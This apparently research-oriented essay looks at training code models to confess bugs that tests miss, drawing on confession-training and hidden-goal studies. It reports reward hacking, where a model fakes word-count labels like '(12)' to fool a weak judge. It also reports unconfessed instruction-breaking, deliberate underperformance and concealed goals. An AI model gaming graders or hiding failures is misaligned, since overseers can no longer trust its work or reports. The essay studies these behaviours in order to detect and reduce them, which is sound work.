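Let v be the chance that the judge accepts a true bug report, and f the chance that it accepts a false claim that the code works. Honesty earns more reward when v is greater than f. If the tests are the judge and their miss rate is m, then v is 1 − m and f is m, so v falls as f rises. A judge that reads the report can have a high f and an even higher v, because the report shows it where to look. It may overlook the century rule for leap years on its own, but if the report mentions 1900, it only has to check that year. If it accepts 90% of true reports and 60% of false claims, honesty earns an average reward of 0.9 and the false claim earns 0.6. Tests with a 60% miss rate would give 0.4 and 0.6.

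OpenAI tested the idea with a deliberately weak judge, which scored both the answers and the confessions. The tasks set an exact word count for each sentence. One asked for a letter from a chef in which the sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge caught fewer bad answers, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

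In separate tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained this way broke an instruction without confessing it in an average of 4.4% of cases. Barak and colleagues also found that when the model had behaved badly, training made it more likely to say plainly that it had failed an objective, rather than that it was unsure. On a test where the model had a reason to underperform deliberately, its confessions seemed to get worse after training, though most of the worse ones were borderline cases in which it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why.

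### What confessions can do for subtle bugs

Almost all of the missed confessions came from confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its own mistake. Barak and colleagues likewise report that a model is more likely to confess deliberate misbehaviour than an honest error. This makes sense, since a model that cheated on purpose can describe what it did and supply the evidence.

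Many bugs that tests miss are honest errors. A model that never considered century years can't confess to mishandling them. If it noticed the problem with 1900 and left it in, the bug resembles the false word counts, and confession training should help. In between, a model may have only a vague doubt, which it can list under uncertainties without giving a failing input, but the judge then has little to check.

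The form of the confession might help a model find some bugs by making it consider each requirement in turn. A model that must say whether its function is right for every Gregorian year may only then think of 1900. But Barak and colleagues warn that a model may confess honestly about what people ask and not about what they didn't think to ask.

A confession judge could also bring back the original problem. If the developer gives the judge the test results, it may treat a pass as proof that a reported bug isn't real. Without the results, it may accept reports of bugs that don't exist, so it would help to have the judge run any input that the confession names. The experiment with the weak judge doesn't show how often either error would occur, because a miscounted sentence is much easier to verify than a bug in a large project.

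Confession training also updates the model that writes the code, so it could change how that model codes even though the two rewards are separate. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of added weights that is switched off while the main model works.

### Two questions with different labels

A developer can also keep the test results as labels but use them only to score predictions about passing the tests. The model estimates how likely the program is to pass the hidden tests and, separately, how likely it is to be correct. The developer uses the test results to reward the first estimate for every program, but rewards the second only on a small set of carefully checked programs.

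The gap between the answers indicates how weak the model thinks the tests are. In the leap-year example, the honest answers of 62% and 5% imply an estimated miss rate of (0.62 − 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.05) = 0.6 for this bug. A developer could sort programs by this gap to decide where to write new tests.

The checked set has to include wrong programs that pass, because the difference between the two questions can't be learned from programs that the tests grade correctly. If 26% of passing programs are wrong, as in SWE-Gym, a random sample of 500 would include about 130 useful cases. Checking all 500 would cost about $4,500, based on the roughly $9 per program that Yao and colleagues spent on their audit.

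This set needs better labels than a typical audit produces. Zhang and colleagues released 1,087 SWE-Gym tasks as verified, but people checked only a sample of the models' judgements and disputed some of the false positives.

A small set may be enough. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) found that training on a few dozen or a few hundred questions often lets a model answer new, unrelated ones with some accuracy, which suggests that the training draws out knowledge the model already has. The paper didn't test whether such training can make answers more than 99% reliable.

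In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it gives a right or deliberately wrong answer to a factual question and then truthfully says which it was. Afterwards, the model also admitted to hidden goals that its instructions had told it to keep secret. Questioning it detected these goals with a score of 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0 for the original model. The training taught the model to admit what it already knew, so similar training on programs might make a model report more of the bugs it has noticed without helping it notice more. Li and colleagues trained the model on the wrong answers as well as the truthful statements that followed. A developer working with code should train only on the reports, to avoid teaching the model to write bugs.

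The main risk is that the model starts to answer both questions in the same way. Test results are easy to collect, so the first question would have far more labels than the second. In Bottman and Oblomkov's logic task, a training update on one kind of problem shifted the model's verdict on the other kind about as much as on the same kind. Both kinds used the same question, though, so wording the two questions differently may reduce the effect. To check, the developer can hold out some incorrect programs that pass the tests and ask the model both questions about them at intervals during training. If the model's estimate that these programs are correct rises towards its estimate that they will pass, it has begun to predict the grader's result in answer to both questions.
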